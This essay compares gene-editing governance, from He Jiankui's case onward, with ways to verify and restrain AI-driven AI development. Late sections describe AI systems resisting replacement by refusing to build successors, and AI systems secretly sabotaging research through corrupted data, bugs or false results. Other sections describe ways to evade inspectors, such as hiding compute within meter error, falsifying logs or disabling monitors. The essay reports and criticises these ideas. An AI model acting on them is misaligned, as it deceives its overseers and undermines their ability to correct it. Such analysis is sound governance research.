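He Jiankui registered the trial on 8 November 2018, after the twins were born in October. MIT Technology Review reports that his team had submitted a paper to *Nature* by about 19 November. On 25 November, MIT Technology Review used documents from the trial registry to break the story, and he announced the births on YouTube. The late registration exposed him, but only after the twins were born.

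The organizers of the Hong Kong summit had invited He Jiankui to speak before they knew about the gene-edited babies. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall that some of the organizers questioned him privately, then kept him on the programme for the sake of openness. He showed about 60 slides in 20 minutes to some 400 people in the hall and more than a million online. Baltimore then told the audience, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

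Baltimore was right about the colleagues who stayed silent, but the prospect of a large reward for being first also contributed to the failure. He Jiankui had public money, a place in a prestigious national talent programme and stakes in several biotechnology companies, and Greely thinks he expected to be hailed as a hero. For a few hours he was, when the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated a "historical breakthrough". It deleted the article once the condemnation began.

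On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that his collaborator Zhang Renli received two years in prison and another, Qin Jinzhou, received a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court said all three had broken state rules in pursuit of profit. It heard the case in private to protect the families.

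The charge was illegal medical practice. China's 2003 guidelines clearly forbade transferring an edited embryo but did not make it a crime, so the prosecution relied on the fact that none of the three had a licence to practise medicine. A qualified doctor who did the same thing might have been harder to convict. Liu (2020) notes in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* that similar conduct could bring up to 10 years in prison in Britain and 20 in France.

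### What China changed

China has since closed the gap in its criminal law. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes a 2020 amendment that made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos in a person or an animal. The worst cases can bring up to seven years in prison. The Civil Code adopted the same year also covers research on human genes and embryos.

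China's government set up a national ethics committee for science and technology, and in 2023 it extended its ethics review rules to new techniques such as gene editing. Guidelines from July 2024 prohibit trials of heritable editing until the safety issues are resolved and there is "a broad social consensus". China has now adopted the condition that the summit organizers dropped in 2018, though Zou and colleagues read the guidelines as more favorable to innovation than earlier policy. They also complain that three agencies share responsibility for genome editing and none leads, so a warning could still go unaddressed.

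A death in Shanghai suggests that secrecy remains a problem. *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a six-year-old girl died in March 2025, days after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a neurodevelopmental condition. The public learned of her death in July 2026, from an investigation by *Science* and Retraction Watch. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the medical school has opened an inquiry. The new crime would not apply because the treatment edited body cells. But the trial took place under the strengthened ethics rules, and the death still went undisclosed for about 16 months.

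### Rebrikov, and the companies that came later

In June 2019, while He Jiankui's case was still unresolved, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to transfer embryos with an edited CCR5 gene. He then proposed editing embryos to prevent an inherited form of deafness, for couples where both partners had two faulty copies of the same gene. The medical argument for this was stronger than He Jiankui's, because such couples have no unaffected embryo to select. Many deaf people would still dispute that deafness justifies the risk.

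Rebrikov announced his plans and said he would seek permission. In October 2019 Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature. Zou and colleagues say he has not gone ahead because he never obtained approval. Publicity and the prosecution in China may also have made him more cautious, but the refusal appears to have been enough. Nobody had to detect anything, because he asked first. His case is good evidence that a permission rule can stop an ambitious scientist who accepts it, but it is little help in judging whether the rule would stop someone who doesn't.

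Two American companies, Manhattan Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco, formed in 2025 to work on embryo editing. Both said they would begin with research. Preventive raised about $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules might allow embryo editing. Neither company is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

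The American budget rider does little to stop a company from arranging a transfer abroad. Ctrl Alt Human argues that a ban in some countries moves the work elsewhere more than it stops it. A company is easier to watch than He Jiankui's small team was, because it has investors, staff and a public name. But it also has money to look for a willing government, and if it finds one, it will not need to forge anything.

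### Who might do the same with AI

A frontier developer could break a ban on AI-driven AI development more easily than He Jiankui broke the rules against using gene-edited embryos to start a pregnancy. He had to find patients and deceive a clinic. The developer would already have the model, the chips and the staff, and could widen its agents' permissions by changing a software setting. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might not notice.

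A government could also break the rule, in a military data centre exempt from its own laws, and could jail anyone who revealed it. Other governments might then have to decide whether to attack first based on an uncertain accusation.

A group with a stolen or downloaded copy of a model's weights would avoid the cost of training the model. It would still need enough chips to run the model and test the model's ideas, but it could rent them from several providers under different names. The group might also have no known address and no licence that a regulator could revoke.

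### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how one government could check another's promises about large AI projects, defined as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. Each government would declare what its data centres were being used for. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declarations were true and that nobody was doing large-scale AI work elsewhere.

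Suppose a government declares a training run. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They could also compare the total computation required by all the declared jobs with the amount the chips did, estimated from their power use. If the chips did more, someone left a job out. To find undeclared data centres, inspectors would need to trace chips, study satellite images and talk to people.

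Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six "layers":

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which programs and models each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers who may be untrustworthy |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
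| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether declared jobs account for all the computation | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations and hidden sites | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Evidence of any violation | Other countries can't easily check it |

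Several imperfect methods can add up to a good one. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and the chances were independent, all six together would catch it with probability

1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%

But the three layers that rely on people could all fail for the same reason, for example because only a handful of loyal staff knew about the violation. The other three would then catch it about 66% of the time. The 30% chance for each layer is only an illustration, and the current chances are worse. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around the hardware methods until engineers improve them substantially. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner.

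Another difficulty is that these methods can verify rules about models, data and code, but not whether the person who approved a training run understood it. An international agreement would therefore need rules that inspectors could check from evidence in a data centre. For instance, they could check a waiting period by looking for signs that a new model had worked on its successor too early. They could check a cap on automated research only if the two governments had agreed how to classify each job.

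No government will let a rival's inspectors copy its best model, so Baker and colleagues want devices that analyse the data on site and report only whether the rule is being followed. Both sides would have to examine these devices closely, since either might try to hide a spying tool in one.

### Research that is too small to see

The methods are weakest against research that needs little computing power. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale work, partly because checking it would intrude on ordinary computer users. They think only the chip features and the devices between chips might reveal small uses of a powerful model.

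Automated AI research might fit below their threshold. If a site has 100,000 chips and its power meters are accurate to within 2%, an operator could hide the work of 2,000 chips in that margin. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could one day match the work of 2 million to 20 million researchers. If that took a million chips, the hidden 2,000 could do the work of 4,000 to 40,000 researchers. The million is an assumption to simplify the arithmetic, but the hidden workforce would still be large if the actual number were several times higher.

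Those researchers would still need computing power for experiments. It is unsettled whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, a hidden group would soon fall behind or have to use enough chips for inspectors to notice. If small experiments are enough, the group could keep improving its software unseen, and an intelligence explosion would also be more likely, so verification would be least effective when it was most needed.

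Training a large successor would probably expose the group. But the group might avoid a large training run by improving an existing model in many small rounds, or by finding a way to train with much less computing power. Treaty inspectors who monitored only large data centres would then miss the research and might miss the resulting model.

A developer could limit the use of stolen models by encrypting their weights so that only approved chips could read them. A copied file would then be useless on other chips. The encryption would have to be in place before the theft, and it would not restrict the use of weights that a company has already published.

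### When detection is not enough

Baker and colleagues leave enforcement to others, and nuclear inspection shows how much remains to be done after a violation is found. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency referred the case to the UN Security Council the next year. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping the programme.

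False alarms would make governments even more hesitant. If inspectors checked 200 data centres every month and 1% of the checks wrongly suggested cheating, they would raise 24 false alarms a year. An agreement should specify in advance what follows an ambiguous result, perhaps a visit within days and a halt to the disputed computing job until the visit is over. Arms inspectors often treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, which at least prevents a government from gaining by refusing inspections.

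### Punishing and preventing

Punishment after the event can't remove an edit from a living child or recall a model that has spread. It can only discourage the next person. If p is the chance that an offender is caught and punished, L what the punishment would cost and G the expected gain, a calculating offender will hold back only when

p × L > G

It would take a penalty above $2 billion to deter a developer that expected to gain $1 billion by breaking the rule and had an even chance of getting away with it. California's SB 53 doesn't ban automated research, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

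Prison is a stronger threat to executives than a fine, but it may not deter someone who expects success to excuse him. He Jiankui seems to have expected that, although he had no clear law to fear. An executive who believed that AI would soon cure cancer might think the same. A penalty also works only if the state can still impose it, and a company or government that won the kind of lead Chan and colleagues describe might be too powerful for any state to punish.

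Scientists can also punish one another. Greely wanted colleagues, journals and funders to shun He Jiankui for a very long time, and cited Martin Cline, an American researcher whose career never recovered after he tried unapproved gene therapy in 1980. Yet He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon announced a new laboratory to work on genetic diseases. An AI developer that funds its own research and keeps it secret needs its colleagues' approval even less.

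Penalties should do more good when they apply to earlier and smaller acts. He Jiankui forged an approval and swapped blood samples before any doctor transferred an edited embryo, and catching either offence would have prevented the births. The equivalents for AI are falsifying a log, disabling a monitor or hiding chips from an inspector. A prosecutor could prove these without showing that the research was dangerous, and could act before a successor system existed. Penalties for helpers may also work better than penalties for leaders. An engineer or a cloud company takes much of the legal risk for a small share of the credit, so the threat of a moderate penalty may be enough to make them refuse to help.

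Preventing a violation requires someone to check for authorization before the work begins. A fertility clinic could confirm an ethics approval directly with the committee named on it. Similarly, a data-centre operator could be required to confirm a customer's licence with the regulator before starting a large training run. This would catch a forged licence, but it would not help where the developer owns the data centre.

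The strictest form of prevention is a chip that won't run unlicensed work. Baker and colleagues note that such hardware would enforce a rule as well as verify compliance. It would also give whoever controlled the licences the power to shut down a rival company, or another country's hospitals and banks if they used the same chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. If China and the United States both had to agree, neither could abuse the power alone, but a country that broke the rule could block action against itself.

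## Which features of gene-editing governance carry over to AI

He Jiankui is the only person known to have broken the rule against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although the tools have been cheap and widely available for more than a decade. That record is encouraging for AI only if the rule caused the restraint. Laws or scientists' disapproval may have deterred people, or hardly anyone may have wanted the procedure. If weak demand explains most of the restraint, the record is a poor guide to AI, whose development several rich companies are competing to automate.

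### Why restraint has mostly held

Countries without a ban offer a test of the legal explanation. Of the 106 countries that Baylis and colleagues surveyed, 31 had no prohibition, yet nobody has reported an edited birth in any of them. Even where rules on clinical use existed, some were too vague to tell scientists what was allowed, according to a survey of 18 countries that Kaan and colleagues cite.

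Mitochondrial replacement is a useful comparison because the United States forbids it as well as embryo editing. It is still experimental, but some patients have traveled to get it from a few clinics in countries such as Mexico and Ukraine. Those clinics could presumably offer embryo editing too, but none is known to have done so. The law has still had some effect. Rebrikov stopped when Russia didn't give him approval, and the American budget rider keeps companies out of a rich market.

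Professional norms are harder to test, because nobody records the experiments that scientists decided against. They should matter least to people with private money, who don't need grants or their colleagues' approval. Privately funded companies with plans to edit embryos have started to appear. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, had closed by the end of 2025, but Manhattan's founder, Cathy Tie, now runs another, Origin Genomics. Origin is testing its technology on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). In April, Undark (2026) described a three-day meeting meant to introduce investors to companies and teach interested parents the science. Norms evidently no longer stop people from openly planning to edit embryos, though they may still make it hard to hire embryologists.

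The evidence for weak demand is better. Parents who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested. A clinic removes five to ten cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and transfers an embryo without the disease. Testing is useless only when every embryo will be affected, usually because both parents have the same recessive disease.

In 2019, Viotti, Victor and colleagues, in *Estimating Demand for Germline Genome Editing*, calculated how rare such couples are. About 30,000 Americans have cystic fibrosis, or one in 10,964. If people paired at random, the chance that both members of a couple had it would be

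(1/10,964)² ≈ 1 in 120 million

That works out to about one American couple of reproductive age, and one birth every 15 years. The estimate for sickle cell disease among African Americans is about four births a year, and for all the common recessive disorders together it is fewer than a dozen.

Random pairing is a doubtful assumption, since people with the same illness may meet through hospitals or support groups. The figure also leaves out couples for whom testing is possible but difficult. In one large study, 7.1% of testing cycles produced no healthy embryo to transfer, and an older woman may not have many more chances. Undark's *Advocacy Groups Express Mixed Views on Embryo Editing* (2026) reports that Viotti's team still estimated fewer than 100 births a year, across 19 disorders, when it counted such couples. A team that included Tie projected more than 100 edited embryos a year for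 four diseases, or over 2,500 if every couple at high risk used IVF and chose editing. Several of Viotti's team worked at a fertility clinic, where embryo testing is a regular part of the business, and Tie sells embryo editing. Even 2,500 is only about 1% of the 245,000 IVF cycles Americans go through each year.

Consistent with these numbers, none of the patient groups that answered Undark's questions about funding had paid for embryo-editing research. Edward Neilan, a geneticist who has advised couples for 20 years, could not recall a family saying the existing options weren't good enough. Pat Furlong, who lost two sons to Duchenne muscular dystrophy, said she would have used editing "in a heartbeat", but the charity she founded spends its money on people who have the disease now.

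A fourth possibility is that clinics are waiting for a technique that works. Scientific American reported that Egli's team thought clinical use was premature even after its results improved. For now, this is hard to tell apart from weak demand, because little would happen in either case.

| If restraint rests mainly on... | We should see... | So far |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Edited births where no law forbids them | None known |
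| Professional norms | Attempts once private money replaces grants | Companies, but no known pregnancies |
| Weak demand | Few customers even where editing is legal, until someone finds a more popular use | Little interest from patient groups |
| An unready technique | Attempts soon after someone shows that it is safe | Nobody has shown this |

The most informative test of law and norms would come if gene editing became reliable and a company offered it for height or intelligence, both of which Bootstrap Bio had signalled an interest in. Many more parents might want those edits than want to avoid a rare disease. If clinics in permissive countries still refused to provide them, that would be much stronger evidence than exists now that law and norms restrain the use of gene editing.

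Weak demand and a technique that isn't ready seem to explain most of the current restraint in gene editing, with law helping to keep investors away. But the demand can come from scientists rather than patients. The couples in He Jiankui's experiment needed fertility treatment, and he edited their embryos because he wanted to be first.

The gene-editing record is therefore weak evidence that a rule could hold back a frontier developer. Cases where people gave up something they badly wanted would be better evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) says people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even when many thought them inevitable. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect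 volunteers. Researchers picked these cases because somebody had hesitated, so the cases can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens. Also, a country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas instead, and doing so doesn't give a rival a decisive lead.

### The two cases, feature by feature

| Feature | Heritable editing | AI-driven AI development | Easier to govern |
|---|---|---|---|
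| Capable actors | Any fertility clinic with a skilled scientist | A handful of frontier developers, and perhaps some governments | AI, for now |
| Cost of acting | A laboratory, a clinic and a willing couple | Billions of dollars for a newcomer, very little for a frontier developer | AI, but only against newcomers |
| Commercial and military gain | Small so far | Very large | Editing |
| Speed of spread | One child at a time, then by inheritance | New models within months, copies almost at once | Editing |
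| Chance of detection | Poor before a birth | Good for large data centres, poor for the research inside them | Mixed |
| Reversibility | None for a living child | Good until a model escapes or its methods spread | AI, early on |
| Who bears the harm | The child and later descendants | Possibly everyone | Editing |
| Expert agreement | Broad, that clinical use is premature | Strong on the danger, weak on what will happen | Editing |
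| Public aversion | Strong against enhancement, weak against therapy | Strong against unproven superhuman AI, little measured on automated research | Unclear |

The biggest advantage for governing AI is the small number of frontier developers. A regulator could identify every one of them, whereas hundreds of American fertility clinics already handle embryos. Having fewer developers also makes it less likely that one will misjudge the danger and go ahead. Most of them are American, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this makes a short pause by one country possible, although a long one would need worldwide enforcement.

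This advantage will probably shrink. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A group that downloaded an open model would still need a great many chips to do much research with it, but better methods could reduce that number. The high cost of entry also doesn't stop a developer that already owns the chips.

The most important difference between gene editing and AI is how much there is to gain. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are investing a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. AI also has no obvious equivalent of embryo testing, which gave nearly all the parents what they wanted without gene editing.

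The closest thing to a substitute is a proposal by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, in an essay on the blog Noahpinion. If research ever has to slow down, they propose that the government encourage developers to move people and chips from the riskiest automated work to other uses, such as research on controlling AI systems or applied tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A patient waiting for a cure might do just as well under this plan, but the companies making the decision may need to be paid or compelled to accept it, because they also want better models than their competitors have, and a protein tool won't give them that.

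A large data centre is easier to detect than embryo editing because it takes years to build and uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, while an embryologist needs only a microscope and a room. Outsiders who find the data centre still have to learn what its chips are doing. Kaan and colleagues worry that strict rules send scientists to laxer countries, as they think happened with stem cell research. An AI developer could not move its chips so easily, though it could quickly send a model to an existing data centre abroad.

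The people whom a mistake would harm are easier to identify in gene editing than in AI. An edited child has parents and a doctor, and may one day be able to sue. Disease charities can speak for future patients. A runaway AI system might harm people all over the world who had never heard of its developer. If patient groups join the debate over AI, they may well ask for faster research.

Industry opinion looks somewhat similar in the two fields. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* notes that a good number of biotech companies have consistently opposed heritable editing. In AI, the 1,300 employees who asked for tools to pace development came from every American frontier company, and Fist and Khan add that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. But the biotech groups asked for a ban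 on something their members didn't sell, while the AI employees asked their government to prepare for a possible slowdown, which doesn't yet require their employers to give anything up.

Strong public feeling could help or hurt AI governance. People can picture an edited baby, but automated research happens out of sight and may attract little attention until something goes wrong. Fist and Khan fear that politicians would then pass drastic, poorly targeted laws, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. The ban would slow research but also block computing power that could help with other problems.

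### Which instruments transfer

None of the five main instruments would work for AI exactly as biologists used it.

Summit statements would not restrain AI developers. They influence scientists who care what their colleagues think, and they failed to stop He Jiankui even in a field where most experts agreed. AI developers pay for their own research, have far more to gain and employ many of the experts who would write the statement. A summit might still produce wording that governments later adopt, as China did when it put "a broad social consensus" into its 2024 guidelines. That wording would need to include a test for whether consensus exists, which the biologists left out.

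A registry carries over to AI with changes. WHO's gene-editing registry is voluntary and draws on incomplete trial databases, so people rarely notice a missing entry. If a law required entries from five named developers, a missing one would be obvious the same day. The entries would have to cover internal decisions, and inspectors would need to check them because a company could file an incomplete entry.

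A voluntary, open-ended moratorium doesn't carry over to AI, because developers have too much to lose by waiting. Scientists could support a ten-year halt to heritable editing because they had no product close to sale, but an AI company that stopped for ten months might fall behind its competitors. A short halt that the law imposes on every domestic developer is more promising, because there are few of them and none would fall behind the others. The halt should cover a defined act, such as using a new model to train its successor, and leave other work alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would let narrow systems for biology and medicine continue even during a long moratorium. That would reduce the harm to patients, and probably the political pressure to end the halt early.

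National licensing is the most promising of the five, though it too would need changes. Britain's system worked because the clinic needed a licence before it acted and each approval affected one family. The same legal structure would suit AI, because a small number of applicants with large, fixed premises would be easier to supervise than a scattered profession. But AI models spread faster than inherited genes, so the agency would have to grant permission in stages. It would also need similar rules in other countries with frontier developers, because the effects of a mistake would cross borders.

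Professional sanctions carry over poorly to AI because nobody needs a licence to train a model. A doctor who edits embryos, by contrast, can lose the right to practise, and the Chinese court convicted He Jiankui's team of practising medicine without a licence. Kaan and colleagues point to ethics codes and clinical-trial standards that spread without a treaty, but hospitals, journals and drug regulators backed them.

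AI companies depend on scarce engineers, and a group of them could delay an unlicensed project by refusing to work on it. A law could protect those who refused. The engineers' leverage would weaken as AI systems took over their jobs, and it might disappear when it was most needed.

### Would AI systems hold back on their own?

All of these instruments rely on people to restrain other people, but the law professor Peter Salib has suggested that AI systems might do some of the restraining. He argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a system able to build a better successor would often have good reason not to, because the successor could threaten it for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people.

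Suppose a developer trains a system to make paper clips, and it learns to make them by bending metal. Training rewards whatever leads to paper clips, so the system may come to pursue bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to pursue that instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first system's standards it is a failure and a dangerous rival for the metal. The first system could prevent this only by finding its own goals among billions of learned numbers and copying them into the successor, which is as hard for it as for human researchers.

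Whether a system holds back depends on the order in which it learns to recognize this danger, improve AI, and align a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks this order, from easiest to hardest, is the most likely. Most people can follow the argument about danger, few can improve a frontier model, and nobody has solved alignment. A system that could do the first two but not the third would wait. If the decision were up to the AI systems, progress would therefore level off at around human ability, and people would have a chance to solve alignment first.

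Alignment might instead turn out to be easier than improving AI, in which case a system could improve itself without risking a successor that doesn't share its goals. Salib replies that people would probably have solved such an easy problem already. That is reasonable, but it assumes that aligning a successor is about equally hard for people and machines. An AI system that could read its own internal workings better than researchers can might learn to align its own successors before people do.

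Experience since 2024 gives little reason to rely on the pause. Anthropic's models lead about a quarter of its research work, and much of that work goes towards better models, so developers don't have to wait for a system to want a successor. They could also retrain or discard any model that refused to help, and keep those that didn't object. This doesn't refute Salib, who was writing about systems that pursue their own goals and who warned that people might push AI forward regardless.

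Salib suggests that AI systems might coordinate to corrupt data, add bugs to code or produce false results in order to stop people from improving AI. This would be alarming even if it prevented a dangerous successor, because it is the kind of sabotage that a developer's reviewers are supposed to catch, and a system that could secretly block a successor could probably also shape one to suit itself.

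Salib says he is speaking metaphorically when he refers to AI systems' fears and reasons. His argument needs only systems that act as if they had them, so it gives no grounds for letting AI systems help decide. If AI systems can be harmed, perhaps by being replaced, that could be a separate ground, because the all-affected principle would then seem to cover them. Nobody has settled whether they can be harmed. Even if they can, a vote would be a bad way to protect them, because a developer could train a model to vote yes and then make a million copies of it.

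A model's objections could still count as evidence, since they might reveal flaws that people had missed. A licence might require the developer to ask the current model about the planned successor, under conditions set by an outside evaluator, and to keep a record of the answers. The model's agreement would be weaker evidence than its objections because the developer trained it. Gene-editing governance offers no precedent for how to weigh these answers, because nobody can question a child who doesn't exist yet.

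### Does the comparison mislead?

A critic could say that biologists never faced the problem AI poses. They spent ten years debating a procedure that few people wanted and no army needed, and the technique improved slowly enough to leave time for three summits. A legislator who followed their example might spend years trying to define public consensus while developers finished automating their research. The critic might prefer to learn from nuclear weapons, which involved rival states, enormous stakes and large sites that inspectors could visit. Many scholars already do so. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, on subjects from military strategy to domestic safety rules.

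The critic is right about the successes. Ten years of restraint under weak demand can't show that restraint would survive strong demand, so the gene-editing record isn't proof that AI developers can be held back.

The failures of gene-editing governance are more useful, since Hatz lists warnings about failed approaches among the benefits of an analogy, and genetics has several. Summit organizers dropped the condition of public agreement within three years, when hardly any money was involved. Scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans kept quiet, though they had little to gain from his success. If undefined conditions and informal reporting failed when people had so little to gain, they will probably do worse in AI when an employee's shares or a country's military lead is at stake.

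A failure in gene-editing governance is a good reason to expect the same failure with AI only where AI is harder to govern. WHO's registry couldn't reveal a small experiment in one of many clinics, but that is a weak reason to expect a compulsory register to miss the work of a few companies with huge data centres. Anyone applying a lesson from gene editing to AI should ask which feature of gene editing produced it and whether AI shares that feature.

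Nuclear history is a better guide than gene-editing governance to inspections and rivalry between states. Gene-editing governance is more useful on whether experts may take a step on behalf of people who never agreed to it, and on what would count as those people's permission, because biologists have at least tried to answer those questions. People drafting an AI law can avoid repeating the biologists' unsuccessful answers.
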